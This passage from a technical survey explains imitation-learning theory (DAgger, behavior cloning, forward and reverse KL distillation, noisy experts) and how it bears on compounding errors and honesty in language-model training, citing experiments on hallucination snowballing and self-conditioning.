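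1. Run a mixture of the two policies. In round $i$, the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner chooses it otherwise. Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations.
2. Ask the expert which action it would take in each state that the mixture visited.
3. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

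After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that performs best on validation data. The expert's share $\beta_i$ can shrink gradually or drop to zero after the first round, but the guarantee holds only if its average over the rounds approaches zero. Li and colleagues never let the share fall below 0.6, so their runs don't meet this condition.

Ross and colleagues prove the guarantee in two parts. They begin with a learner that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the *learner* visits. Imagine a series of hybrid episodes in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert then takes over. Raising $t$ by one changes who makes a single decision. The learner's total extra cost is therefore the sum of the extra costs of $H$ single decisions, each followed by expert play. If one wrong decision followed by expert play adds at most $\mu$ to the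 total cost, then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu H \epsilon$$

It remains to find a policy with a low error rate on its own states. This is awkward because every update to the policy also changes which states it visits. Ross and colleagues treat training as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy $\hat{\pi}_i$ and then receives a loss function $\ell_i$, which measures how often any given policy would disagree with the expert on the states from that round. The learner's regret, $\gamma_N$, is the gap between its average loss over $N$ rounds and that of the best single policy in hindsight:

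$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat{\pi}_i) \;=\; \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi) \;+\; \gamma_N$$

Retraining on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best in the earlier rounds. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward around a single minimum, this drives the regret toward zero. Once the learner acts alone, the left-hand side is the average error of the policies, each measured on the states it visits. At least one policy must do as well as this average, so if $\epsilon_N$ stands for the first term on the right, some policy's extra cost is at most $\mu H \epsilon_N$ plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu H$.

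This does not quite mean that DAgger turns a loss of 4.9 steps into 0.1. The error $\epsilon_N$ covers every state the learner reached in any round, including those that followed mistakes, where the expert may be harder to copy than on its own path. The comparison also assumes a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. So for language models, the proof gives a reason to expect DAgger to help with drift but does not guarantee that it will.

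### Results in games and handwriting recognition

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. A linear controller learned from a human player how to steer based on the game images. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because most of the human's laps were alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap of data, about 1,000 examples, in each round. Its controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

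In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its demonstrations never showed how to clear an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger reached those positions and collected labels for them. When the expert's share of control was halved each round, Mario travelled an average of about 3,030 per stage, out of roughly 4,250. Removing the expert from control after the first round gave 2,980, possibly because much of the early data then showed Mario stuck in one place.

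DAgger helped even though the expert planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, while the learner had only image features and its recent actions. A likely reason is that an image of Mario against a wall is usually enough to tell that he should jump. The expert's extra knowledge causes problems only when the right action depends on it.

The third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, most resembles text generation because each predicted letter helped predict the next. A model that treated every letter separately got 82 percent of letters right. Supervised training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger raised it to 85.5 percent. The gain is modest, but the words averaged only about eight letters and the previous prediction was a small part of the input, so errors had little chance to compound.

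### Recoverability

How much DAgger can help depends on $\mu$. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, call this recoverability, and define it as the most an episode can lose from one wrong action if the expert takes over afterward. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, DAgger's bound is 0.1 steps for $\mu = 1$ and 1 step for $\mu = 10$. If a mistake can ruin the whole episode, $\mu = 100$ and the bound is 10 steps, the same as for cloning, because an expert's advice after a mistake helps little when nothing can repair it.

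The two bounds alone do not prove that interaction is better, since an upper bound may be too pessimistic and $\epsilon$ may be hard to achieve. Rajaraman and colleagues settled this by asking how much any algorithm must lose, in the worst case, with $N$ episodes of data in a task with $|S|$ states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they proved the following:

- A learner that can act and query the expert can limit its loss to $\mu |S| H / N$, and no algorithm can do better in general.
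- A learner that has only demonstrations can lose $|S| H^2 / N$, even if the expert could recover from any mistake at once.

For $\mu = 1$ and $H = 100$, a learner without interaction may need about 100 times as many episodes for the same guarantee. The proof uses a bad state that the expert never visits, where only one of at least $H$ actions lets the learner escape. The demonstrations don't show which action that is, but a learner that reaches the state can ask the expert. If no action allows escape, asking doesn't help, and an earlier result cited by Rajaraman and colleagues shows that the loss can then grow with $H^2$ even when the learner may query the expert throughout.

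Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, consider small values of $\mu$ unrealistic in risky settings, where a single wrong action can be very harmful. In their method, the expert takes over whenever the harm from the learner's choice would exceed a set threshold, which prevents the most harmful mistakes during training.

The penalty for using demonstrations alone is also a worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues show that it can shrink from $H^2$ to $H$ if the expert follows a linear rule with the same parameters at every step, because each episode then provides $H$ examples of one rule. A language model also uses the same parameters at every position, though it is far from linear. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, find more general conditions under which the quadratic gap disappears.

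### When a simulator can replace the expert

Querying an expert is expensive, especially if the expert is a person. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that a developer can often avoid it. Assuming unlimited data, they distinguish three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Enough demonstrations bring $\epsilon$ to zero, so there are no errors to compound.
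- In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert, and it reaches states that the expert never visits. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable without further queries.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the learner cannot represent the expert, but the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner reaches. No state is more than $C$ times as common in the learner's episodes as in the expert's.

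In the Goldilocks regime, the demonstrations show the right action for every relevant state, but the states appear in the wrong proportions. The developer can run the learner in a simulator, estimate how much more often it visits each demonstrated state than the expert does, and weight the examples accordingly. Repeating this as the learner changes gives a procedure much like DAgger, but it requires no new labels.

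Suppose $C = 20$, $\mu = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$. Plain cloning loses at most $\mu C H \epsilon$, or 2 steps. With weighting, the bound is $\mu H (\epsilon + \gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is now the weighted training error and $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated ratios. If the weighted error is also 0.001 and the ratios are exact, the bound falls to 0.1, the same bound that DAgger achieves with further queries.

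Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems are of this kind, but their experiments don't establish it. They found that common benchmarks were in the easy regime. Trained on 25 expert episodes, plain cloning matched the expert's score of 500 on a pole-balancing task and scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on a simulated walking task. Researchers can't use such benchmarks to test whether a method prevents compounding errors, because errors hardly compound on them even with plain cloning.

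Other work also finds that knowledge of the environment can partly replace an expert. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state but cannot ask for more labels. Its worst-case loss grows with $H^{1.5}$ instead of $H^2$, a tenfold reduction at $H = 100$, and no algorithm can improve on that exponent in general. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) identifies another condition under which a learner that cannot match the expert can still avoid quadratic growth.

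Plain text generation is easy to simulate, because each new token is added to the text so far. Coverage is harder to achieve. Demonstrations rarely contain a false sentence followed by a correction, so there are few such examples to weight more heavily, though a developer could deliberately add some. An agent's environment is harder to simulate than plain text, because it includes users' replies and the results of tool calls.

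### Applying the theory to text generation

| Imitation learning | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all the text so far |
| Action | The next token or, for an agent, a whole turn |
| Horizon $H$ | The number of tokens or turns |
| Expert | The person or model that writes the example answers |
| Mistake | A token or turn that the expert would not have written |
| Failure to recover | A false claim that the model goes on to defend |

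The model that misdates the Iron Bridge and builds on the error resembles the learner that loses 4.9 steps. Spencer and colleagues describe a similar failure in a self-driving car that learns to predict braking from whether it was braking a moment ago, so if it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

In the formal sense, however, the model's false claim may be quite recoverable. The value of $\mu$ depends on what the *expert* could do next, and an expert who took over could write "In fact, the bridge opened in 1781". The result is then one bad sentence and one correction. DAgger suits this case because its labels would include such retractions. Mistakes are unrecoverable in this sense when a correction comes too late, for example after an agent has sent the wrong date to a printer.

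The translation is loose, partly because the proofs assume an expert with one correct action per state. A writer can phrase the same fact in many ways, so a harmless synonym counts as a mistake. If every disagreement were unrecoverable, an error rate of one token in a thousand would spoil about 368 tokens of a 1,000-token answer. Language models differ from any particular writer far more often than that and still produce long, coherent texts, so most disagreements must do very little harm. The bounds that depend on $|S|$ are also uninformative for text, because $|S|$ is the number of possible prefixes, which is enormous.

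The most important difference for honesty is that the loss counts disagreement with the expert, not dishonesty. Suppose the expert writes "1781" and the model doesn't know the year. Inventing "1779" and admitting "I don't know" each count as one mistake, while guessing "1781" by luck counts as none, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the model bluffs less.

A different cost function does not solve this. The bounds hold for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, so a developer could assign a cost of 1 to each claim that the model's own knowledge does not support. But the bounds limit only how much the learner's cost exceeds $J(\pi^*)$, the expert's cost under the same function. In the 100-question example, the expert gave 30 answers that the model did not know, so $J(\pi^*)$ is 30, and a learner that copied the expert perfectly would also have a cost of 30.

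Reweighting fails in that example because the questions in training and in use have the same distribution, so every weight is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model is outside the easy regime because it lacks the demonstrator's knowledge, and covering more states does not supply that knowledge.

On-policy interaction can help a learner imitate an expert who knows something it doesn't, if the episode eventually reveals the missing information. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning* (2022) studies learners that can infer this information from the history of an episode and recover from early mistakes. Under these conditions, on-policy imitation matches the expert's average performance in the long run, while off-policy methods perform worse. An agent that can look up when the Iron Bridge opened may meet these conditions, but a model that must answer from memory does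 not, because nothing in its own text reveals the date.

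## When theory says supervised learning suffices and when interaction is needed

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound takes the learner's per-step error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead studied how the learner's loss depends on the number of demonstrations. They found that under three conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can beat ordinary supervised training in general. Later papers drop one or another of these conditions, and some of them again find an advantage for interaction.

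### Learning whole answers from single tokens

SFT minimizes the sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the tokens of each demonstration. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so this sum is the answer's negative log-probability. Minimizing it selects the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and statisticians have long known how quickly it converges.

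Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over complete episodes $\tau$:

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_{\tau} \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same episode. If the expert always writes "1781" and the student writes it 90 percent of the time, the distance is about 0.10.

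Let $\Pi$ be the policy class, meaning the set of policies the student can represent, which the theory takes to have a finite size $|\Pi|$. With $n$ demonstrations from an expert in that class, the distance is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, except with a small probability $\delta$. To convert this into lost reward, suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and let $R$ be the most reward an episode can earn. If $V$ is a policy's expected total reward, then

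$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; 4R\, D_H^2 \;\le\; \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $H$ does not appear in the bound. Suppose the logarithm is 20 and there are 10,000 demonstrations. If each answer earns a single score between 0 and 1, the student loses at most 0.016, however long the answers are. If each step can earn up to 1, the student loses at most 1.6 over 100 steps and 3.2 over 200, so doubling the length only doubles the maximum loss.

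The proof uses the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. This chance is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because they follow the same path until they first disagree. If it is low on the expert's episodes, it is therefore also low on the learner's. An episode with no disagreement loses nothing, and any other episode loses at most $R$. Older analyses measured the rate of wrong actions, $\epsilon$, which falls with more demonstrations but not with longer ones, and then bounded the chance of a disagreement by $\epsilon H$. Log loss controls that chance for the whole episode directly, rather than action by action.

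The result needs three conditions:

- The policy class contains the expert, a condition called realizability.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, so that $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with $H$.
- The total reward has a bound $R$. If $R$ grows with the number of steps, so does the loss.

The table shows how the loss grows when the last two change.

| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
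|---|---|---|
| Total of at most $R$ per episode | $R/n$ | $RH/n$ |
| Up to 1 per step | $H/n$ | $H^2/n$ |

The entries omit constants and the logarithm of the policy class's size, or, in the last column, the logarithm of the size of one step's share of the class. Rajaraman and colleagues proved a quadratic gap between cloning and DAgger, which belongs in the bottom right cell. DAgger helps there because its bound depends on the recoverability $\mu$ instead of $R$.

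Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't improve on the bottom left cell in general. Their example is a task with two states, two actions and two possible experts, where the expert loses only one step when recovering from any mistake. Every algorithm still loses at least a constant times $H/n$ in the worst case, even if it can query the expert throughout.

An expert that chooses at random among several actions, as a language model does when it samples, is harder to imitate. The loss then falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and in the worst case the required number of demonstrations again grows with $H^2$, even with interaction.

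Interaction can help in particular cases, though Foster and colleagues call their examples somewhat contrived. In one two-step example, the expert's first move is extremely complicated, but its second move is simple and repairs any bad first move. A learner with only demonstrations must imitate both moves, while DAgger can do badly on the first and learn the repair from a handful of episodes.

### A test with experts the student can represent

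Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the realizable case on language models. They trained a model with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems and used the result as the expert. They then trained the original model to imitate that expert, either by SFT on the expert's answers or by on-policy distillation. The student can represent the expert because the two have the same architecture.

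SFT on the expert's answers matched the expert on all three tasks, with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and no faster. SFT on answers from other sources did much worse. For example, one student was trained on answers to the grade-school problems of the GSM8K benchmark from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95 percent of them. The student fell well short of that model's accuracy.

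Zhang and colleagues conclude that misspecification, the case in which no setting of the student's parameters reproduces the expert, is a key reason on-policy methods do better in practice. The experiment shows SFT failing with experts the student can't represent, but it doesn't test on-policy methods with those same experts, so it supports only half of this conclusion.

### Experts the student cannot represent

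Under misspecification, the natural goal is to do nearly as well as the best student in the class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2(\hat{\pi}, \pi^*) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(\pi, \pi^*) + (\text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows})$$

They prove that for next-token prediction with log loss, $C$ must grow at least in proportion to $H$. If the best available student is at a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert, training may produce one at about 0.01 for answers of 100 tokens and 0.1 for 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants, and more data does not help. If students can assign a probability of zero to something the expert writes, there may be no finite $C$.

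For example, suppose one demonstration in 1,000 is garbled text. Student A writes ordinary answers exactly as the expert does, but gives each garbled token only a hundredth of the expert's probability. Student B matches the expert on garbled text but replaces half the ordinary answers with something else. A is clearly the better student. For answers of $H$ tokens, A's average log loss exceeds the expert's by $0.001 \times H \times \log 100$, or about $0.0046H$, because the extra loss on garbled text accumulates token by token. B's average log loss exceeds the expert's by about $\log 2$, or 0.69, regardless of answer length. Once answers exceed about 150 tokens, B has the lower log loss.

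This does not yet show that interaction is necessary, because Rohatgi and colleagues also describe an offline method that keeps $C$ constant using only the expert's demonstrations. It compares pairs of candidate students by the ratio of their probabilities for a whole demonstration and limits how much any one demonstration can count. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information, but extracting it requires minimizing over one policy and maximizing over another, which is impractical for large models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better than a factor that grows with some power of $H$, even for a simplified class of language models. The barrier also covers some interactive algorithms, because it applies to any method that fits the policy one step at a time. In the example behind that last result, the best student's distance from the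 expert is only $2^{-H}$, so the result may matter little in practice.

Zhang and colleagues find a limit on offline learning that doesn't depend on length and holds even when each answer is a single action. Suppose the expert nearly always gives a good answer that the student can't learn to produce, and only one demonstration in $C$ shows a good answer that it can. With $N$ demonstrations, any offline learner then has a loss of at least about $C\log|\Pi|/N$, up to the maximum of 1. If $C$ is 100, it needs about 100 times as many demonstrations to reach the same loss as when $C$ is 1. A learner that proposes its own answers and sees the probability the expert assigns to each can avoid waiting for the rare demonstration.

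That feedback helps only if the student earns more reward by moving toward actions the expert is more likely to take. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with actions that are points on a plane. A point earns a reward if its vertical coordinate is at least zero, and the expert's points cluster around (−2, 2). Two students learn on-policy from this expert by minimizing the reverse KL divergence. The first can move its cluster up and down but must keep it centered at a horizontal position of zero. It moves to (0, 2), where it earns the reward 97.7 percent of the time. The second must keep the two coordinates of its cluster's center equal. It moves to (0, 0), the nearest it can get to the expert, and earns the reward half the time, although it could have earned it almost always by moving up and to the right.

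### Experts who make mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps realizability but drops the assumption that the demonstrations come from the expert the learner should match. At each step, the demonstrator follows a clean expert with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner must compete with the clean expert.

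From demonstrations alone, the number of episodes needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like

$$n \;\approx\; (1-\eta)^{-(H+2)} \cdot \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}$$

This holds even if the learner knows the noise level and distribution, and a lower bound shows that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. If the learner knows the noise and has online access to the same noisy demonstrator, about $H^2\log|\Pi|/(\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2)$ episodes suffice. If the clean expert has exactly one correct action in each state and the noise is moderate and spread over many actions, the learner doesn't need to know the noise, and the number of episodes needed no longer depends on $H$.

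The exponential arises because the chance that a demonstration contains no errors shrinks by a constant factor with each step. With a 5 percent chance of error at each step, about 0.6 percent of 100-step demonstrations contain no errors, and about one in 29,000 of those with 200 steps. If a state can be reached only through an unbroken run of correct actions, the demonstrations almost never show what to do there. A learner that acts for itself can go to that state and ask the demonstrator for the correct action several times. Each reply is right 95 percent of the time, so a few replies are usually enough to identify the correct action.

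The table gives the factors that depend on length at 5 percent noise, leaving out constants and the terms for $\varepsilon$ and $|\Pi|$.

| Steps, $H$ | Offline, $0.95^{-(H+2)}$ | Online in general, $H^2$ | Online, one correct action per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 190 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 32,000 | 40,000 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 900 million | 160,000 | 1.1 |

The offline factor exceeds $H^2$ only from about 205 steps. This comparison is rough because the general online requirement grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the offline one with $1/\varepsilon$. For tasks with one correct action per state, the last column gives a fairer comparison because both requirements grow with $1/\varepsilon$.

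Sampling from the student was not enough in the experiments. Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate sums. Their noisy teacher corrupted each token with probability 0.2 and produced only noise after the first error. SFT failed to learn the task from this teacher, and so did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries. A variant called NAIL reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that NAIL's student always writes its most likely token instead of sampling. This probably keeps the student from reaching contexts that contain an error, where the teacher's feedback is only noise. With a teacher without noise, SFT learned fastest.

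They also trained a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model on mathematics problems, using a 1-billion-parameter teacher. At normal sampling randomness, the teacher solved 60 percent of the GSM8K test problems, and every on-policy method beat SFT. When the researchers raised the randomness until the teacher solved none, the student still learned only with NAIL using the reverse KL divergence. Because the teacher is larger than the student, the on-policy methods' advantage over SFT at normal randomness may reflect misspecification.

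Sriraman and colleagues propose that noise explains why on-policy distillation beats SFT even when teacher and student share an architecture. Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage in their runs where teacher and student shared an architecture. The noise model may still apply to worse teachers, but shared architecture alone doesn't determine which method works better.

### When on-policy training keeps the worse student

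Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) ask in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* whether a student needs to write its own training text to minimize the reverse KL divergence. On-policy data seems most natural in this case because reverse KL averages over what the student writes.

They first show that common on-policy objectives can pick the wrong student. Their counterexample has two steps and two candidate students, and is easy to restate as an honesty problem. In half of the episodes, the prompt asks for a year, and the student can invent one or not. If it does, it can then defend the invented year or retract it. The students and the teacher behave almost identically in all other situations. The table evaluates the paper's formulas for one convenient setting.

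| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of inventing a year | 0.7% | 99.995% | 0.7% |
| Chance of defending it, once invented | almost 0 | almost 0 | 99.995% |
| Average reverse KL on the student's own text | 0 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| Average reverse KL on text written by A | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |

Student B is far closer to the teacher, because it invents a year so rarely that its bad reaction afterward hardly matters. But suppose training starts with A. Half of the text that A writes contains an invented year. On that text, A gets a penalty of about 5 for inventing the year and none for what follows, while B gets no penalty for the invention and about 20 for defending the claim. The objective therefore keeps A, which continues to produce the same kind of text.

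Liu and colleagues prove that this happens with constant probability, from a random start, for any objective in a broad family. The family includes forward KL, reverse KL, mixtures of the two and clipped versions, and covers methods that reuse all past student text. In this example, starting with demonstrations would have avoided the trap, because B would have scored 0.07 and A 2.5 on the teacher's own episodes. Liu and colleagues analyze a remedy that gives less weight to contexts the candidate under evaluation would seldom have written and caps the total penalty per episode.

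They then show that teacher-written text can be as good as student-written text. If the teacher reveals its full distribution over next tokens at each step, the best guarantees for the two sources have the same form:

$$\text{divergence of the learned student} \;\le\; O(B)\left[\,\text{divergence of the best student} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}\,\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of episodes. The constant $B$ limits how much of a student's divergence can come from rare episodes with very large penalties, and it may grow with answer length.

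If the teacher reveals only its probability for the token that was written, as in the distillation method Thinking Machines described, on-policy learning can need much more data, in the worst case by a factor of up to the number of possible tokens. The student may keep asking about tokens the teacher dislikes without finding the one the teacher prefers, which the teacher's own text would show. Offline learning avoids this increase if, for every episode the student might produce, the teacher's probability is at least some fixed fraction of the student's. However, these are worst-case results for algorithms that compare every policy in a finite class, and nobody can run those algorithms on a large model.

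### How each direction of the KL divergence treats ignorance

Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, argue that the two kinds of distillation differ partly because they aim at different targets. They study one student learning from several teachers $p_i$ with weights $w_i$. Off-policy training with the forward KL leads to a weighted average of the teachers, and on-policy training with the reverse KL leads to a weighted geometric mean:

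$$\pi_{\text{forward}}(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{reverse}}(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i p_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

Suppose an expert teacher with weight 0.9 gives the correct one of ten answers a probability of 0.99, and an uninformed teacher with weight 0.1 gives each answer 0.1. The weighted average gives the correct answer 0.90, while the normalized weighted geometric mean gives it 0.98. Di and colleagues suggest this difference as a reason why students forget less under on-policy distillation.

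The geometric mean can also fail badly. A teacher with a weight of only 0.1 can push the correct answer's probability toward zero by giving it a tiny enough probability, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The arithmetic mean never falls below the expert's own contribution of 0.89. The geometric mean also favors openings that leave many continuations about equally likely, which is a problem for long answers. In one example, an expert with weight 0.9 prefers the right first token by 99 to 1, and the other teacher is uniform. The geometric mean gives the right token a probability of 0.98 when the answer is one token long, about 0.85 at 40 tokens and less than half from 68 tokens onward.

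Di and colleagues' formulas apply directly to knowledge mismatch, although their paper does not discuss abstention. Suppose a set of questions look alike to a student, each with ten equally plausible candidate answers, and the teacher always knows the right one. To the student, this is the same as having ten teachers, each confident of a different candidate. The forward formula is then the one in Gao's argument and produces bluffing, while the reverse formula can produce a different result.

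| Teacher's probability of "I don't know" | Teacher's probability of each wrong answer | Student abstains, forward KL | Student abstains, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1% | 99.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.005% |

A guess by the student is wrong nine times in ten, so its average log-probability under the teacher is very low. "I don't know" scores better than guessing if the teacher assigns it a low but not negligible probability, but if that probability is close to zero, the student learns to guess.

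So reverse KL distillation can in principle teach a student to abstain more often than its teacher, without any reward for honesty. The difference between the two students comes only from the direction of the divergence, since both see the same prompts and neither can drift. The calculation treats each answer as a single choice and assumes that training reaches the exact minimum, so the prediction still needs to be tested in experiments.

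### When checking is easier than generating

Reinforcement learning replaces the teacher's probabilities with a reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, it is puzzling that sampling helps. All the information about which answers are better comes from the people who compared them. Training a reward model on their judgments can only lose some of that information, and sampling more answers from the model being trained adds none.

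Under idealized conditions, fitting a reward model to preferences and then optimizing it provably gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the preferences directly. The conditions are that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences, and that training finds the exact optimum.

Their experiments contradict this equivalence. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with an online version on the task of summarizing posts. Both started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model and used the same human data and settings. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The online version performed clearly better. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline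 DPO, without new human data.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Extra training steps could not account for the result, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed it. The hypothesis they found hardest to reject is that checking an answer takes a simpler rule than producing one. In their maze example, a learner needs to recognize walls and the goal to judge a path, but it needs the right direction at every point to produce one. If training finds simple reward models more easily than complicated policies, reinforcement learning has to search only among the policies that are best for some simple reward. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

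This explanation transfers only partly to factual honesty. Checking whether the Iron Bridge opened in 1781 is no easier than recalling the year, unless the checker can look it up. A reward model that cannot look facts up may therefore have no advantage over the policy. But the rule for when to abstain is very simple, as the threshold $c/(1+c)$ shows. If the grader has an answer key, the argument that sampling adds no information no longer applies, because the grades depend on which facts the model has learned.

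### The conditions in honesty training

Two of the three conditions in Foster and colleagues' result are easy to meet. Language models use the same parameters at every position, and an honesty score for a whole answer has a fixed upper limit. If a developer scores each claim separately, the bound grows in proportion to the number of claims.

Realizability is the difficult condition. A large model can represent a policy that knows when every bridge opened, so the policy class may formally contain the demonstrator. But it then also contains every policy that gives a different set of years. With ten possible answers to each of $M$ unrelated questions, $\log|\Pi|$ is at least $2.3M$, and the bound on lost reward falls below 1 only after about 18 demonstrations per question. The theory therefore supports SFT for teaching facts in the training set but gives no assurance about facts outside it.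 If the class excludes policies that need knowledge the model can't acquire, the setting is misspecified, and the limit that Zhang and colleagues found for offline learning becomes relevant. In the 100-question example, the good answer available to the model on the 40 unfamiliar questions is "I don't know", which the demonstrator gives to 10 of them. Since the model can't distinguish these 40 questions, they can be treated as one, which makes $C$ equal to 4. If the demonstrator never abstains, $C$ is infinite.

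Applying the noisy-expert result to demonstrations that contain false claims is an inference, because Sriraman and colleagues model wrong actions and do not study honesty. The inference seems reasonable for occasional slips, such as those of a writer who gets 5 percent of claims wrong at random. The horizon should then be the number of claims, not tokens. The offline factor is about 3 for an answer with 20 claims, but 900 million for an agent that takes 400 steps, any of which the demonstrator may get wrong.

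The inference is much weaker for knowledge mismatch. Suppose the clean expert is a writer who abstains whenever the model doesn't know the answer. The actual demonstrator answers 30 of the 40 unfamiliar questions, a noise level $\eta$ of 75 percent. The guarantee for unknown noise requires $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$, where $\rho$ is the largest probability the noise distribution assigns to any single action. If a whole answer counts as one action and the ten candidates are equally likely, the left side is 0.825 and the condition holds. If the actions are tokens and every substantive answer opens with "It was", the noise distribution puts all its probability on "It", the left side is 1.5, and the condition fails. Training on more of this demonstrator's labels would then only reinforce the habit of answering.

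## Experiments on error accumulation and interactive correction in language models

The quadratic bound for behavior cloning is based on a learner's worst-case behavior after a mistake, but researchers can observe what language models actually do after one.

### Defending an early mistake

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working them out. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always started with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. ChatGPT was right 39.9 percent of the time and GPT-4 16.6 percent.

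The researchers then asked each model, in a new conversation, about the false claims in its justifications. GPT-4, for example, had said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is really 9685). When asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent. Zhang and colleagues call these rejected claims snowballed hallucinations.

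Of the evidence on drift, this result is the most relevant to honesty, because the model asserted something that it contradicted when asked a separate question. It is less clear that the early mistake caused the later one, since the separate question is much easier than the original. The tested claims were also false by design, so a model that tended to answer "No" would do well without recognizing that they were false.

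Asking the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10 percent for primes and 30 percent for flights. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95 percent of the time. Both models are out of date, and newer ones usually reason before they answer, which removes the most obvious trigger for snowballing.

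### Planting errors in the history

A model could also do worse late in a task just because the text has become long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated this from the effect of earlier mistakes. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so an old error didn't count twice.

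The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. With a clean history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so length was no longer a problem for them, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. The experiment is good causal evidence of drift because only the errors in the history changed. The effect depends on how demanding each step is. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models that only had to add 1 to a counter stayed accurate under conditions that caused failures on the running-sum task.

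Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before answering, showed no self-conditioning even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reinforcement learning used to train this mode may have taught the models to aim at solving the task instead of continuing the text plausibly. Another possible explanation is that the history leaves out the models' earlier reasoning, so they approach each turn afresh. In favor of the second explanation, the models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers, and deleting the history also helped models that don't reason.

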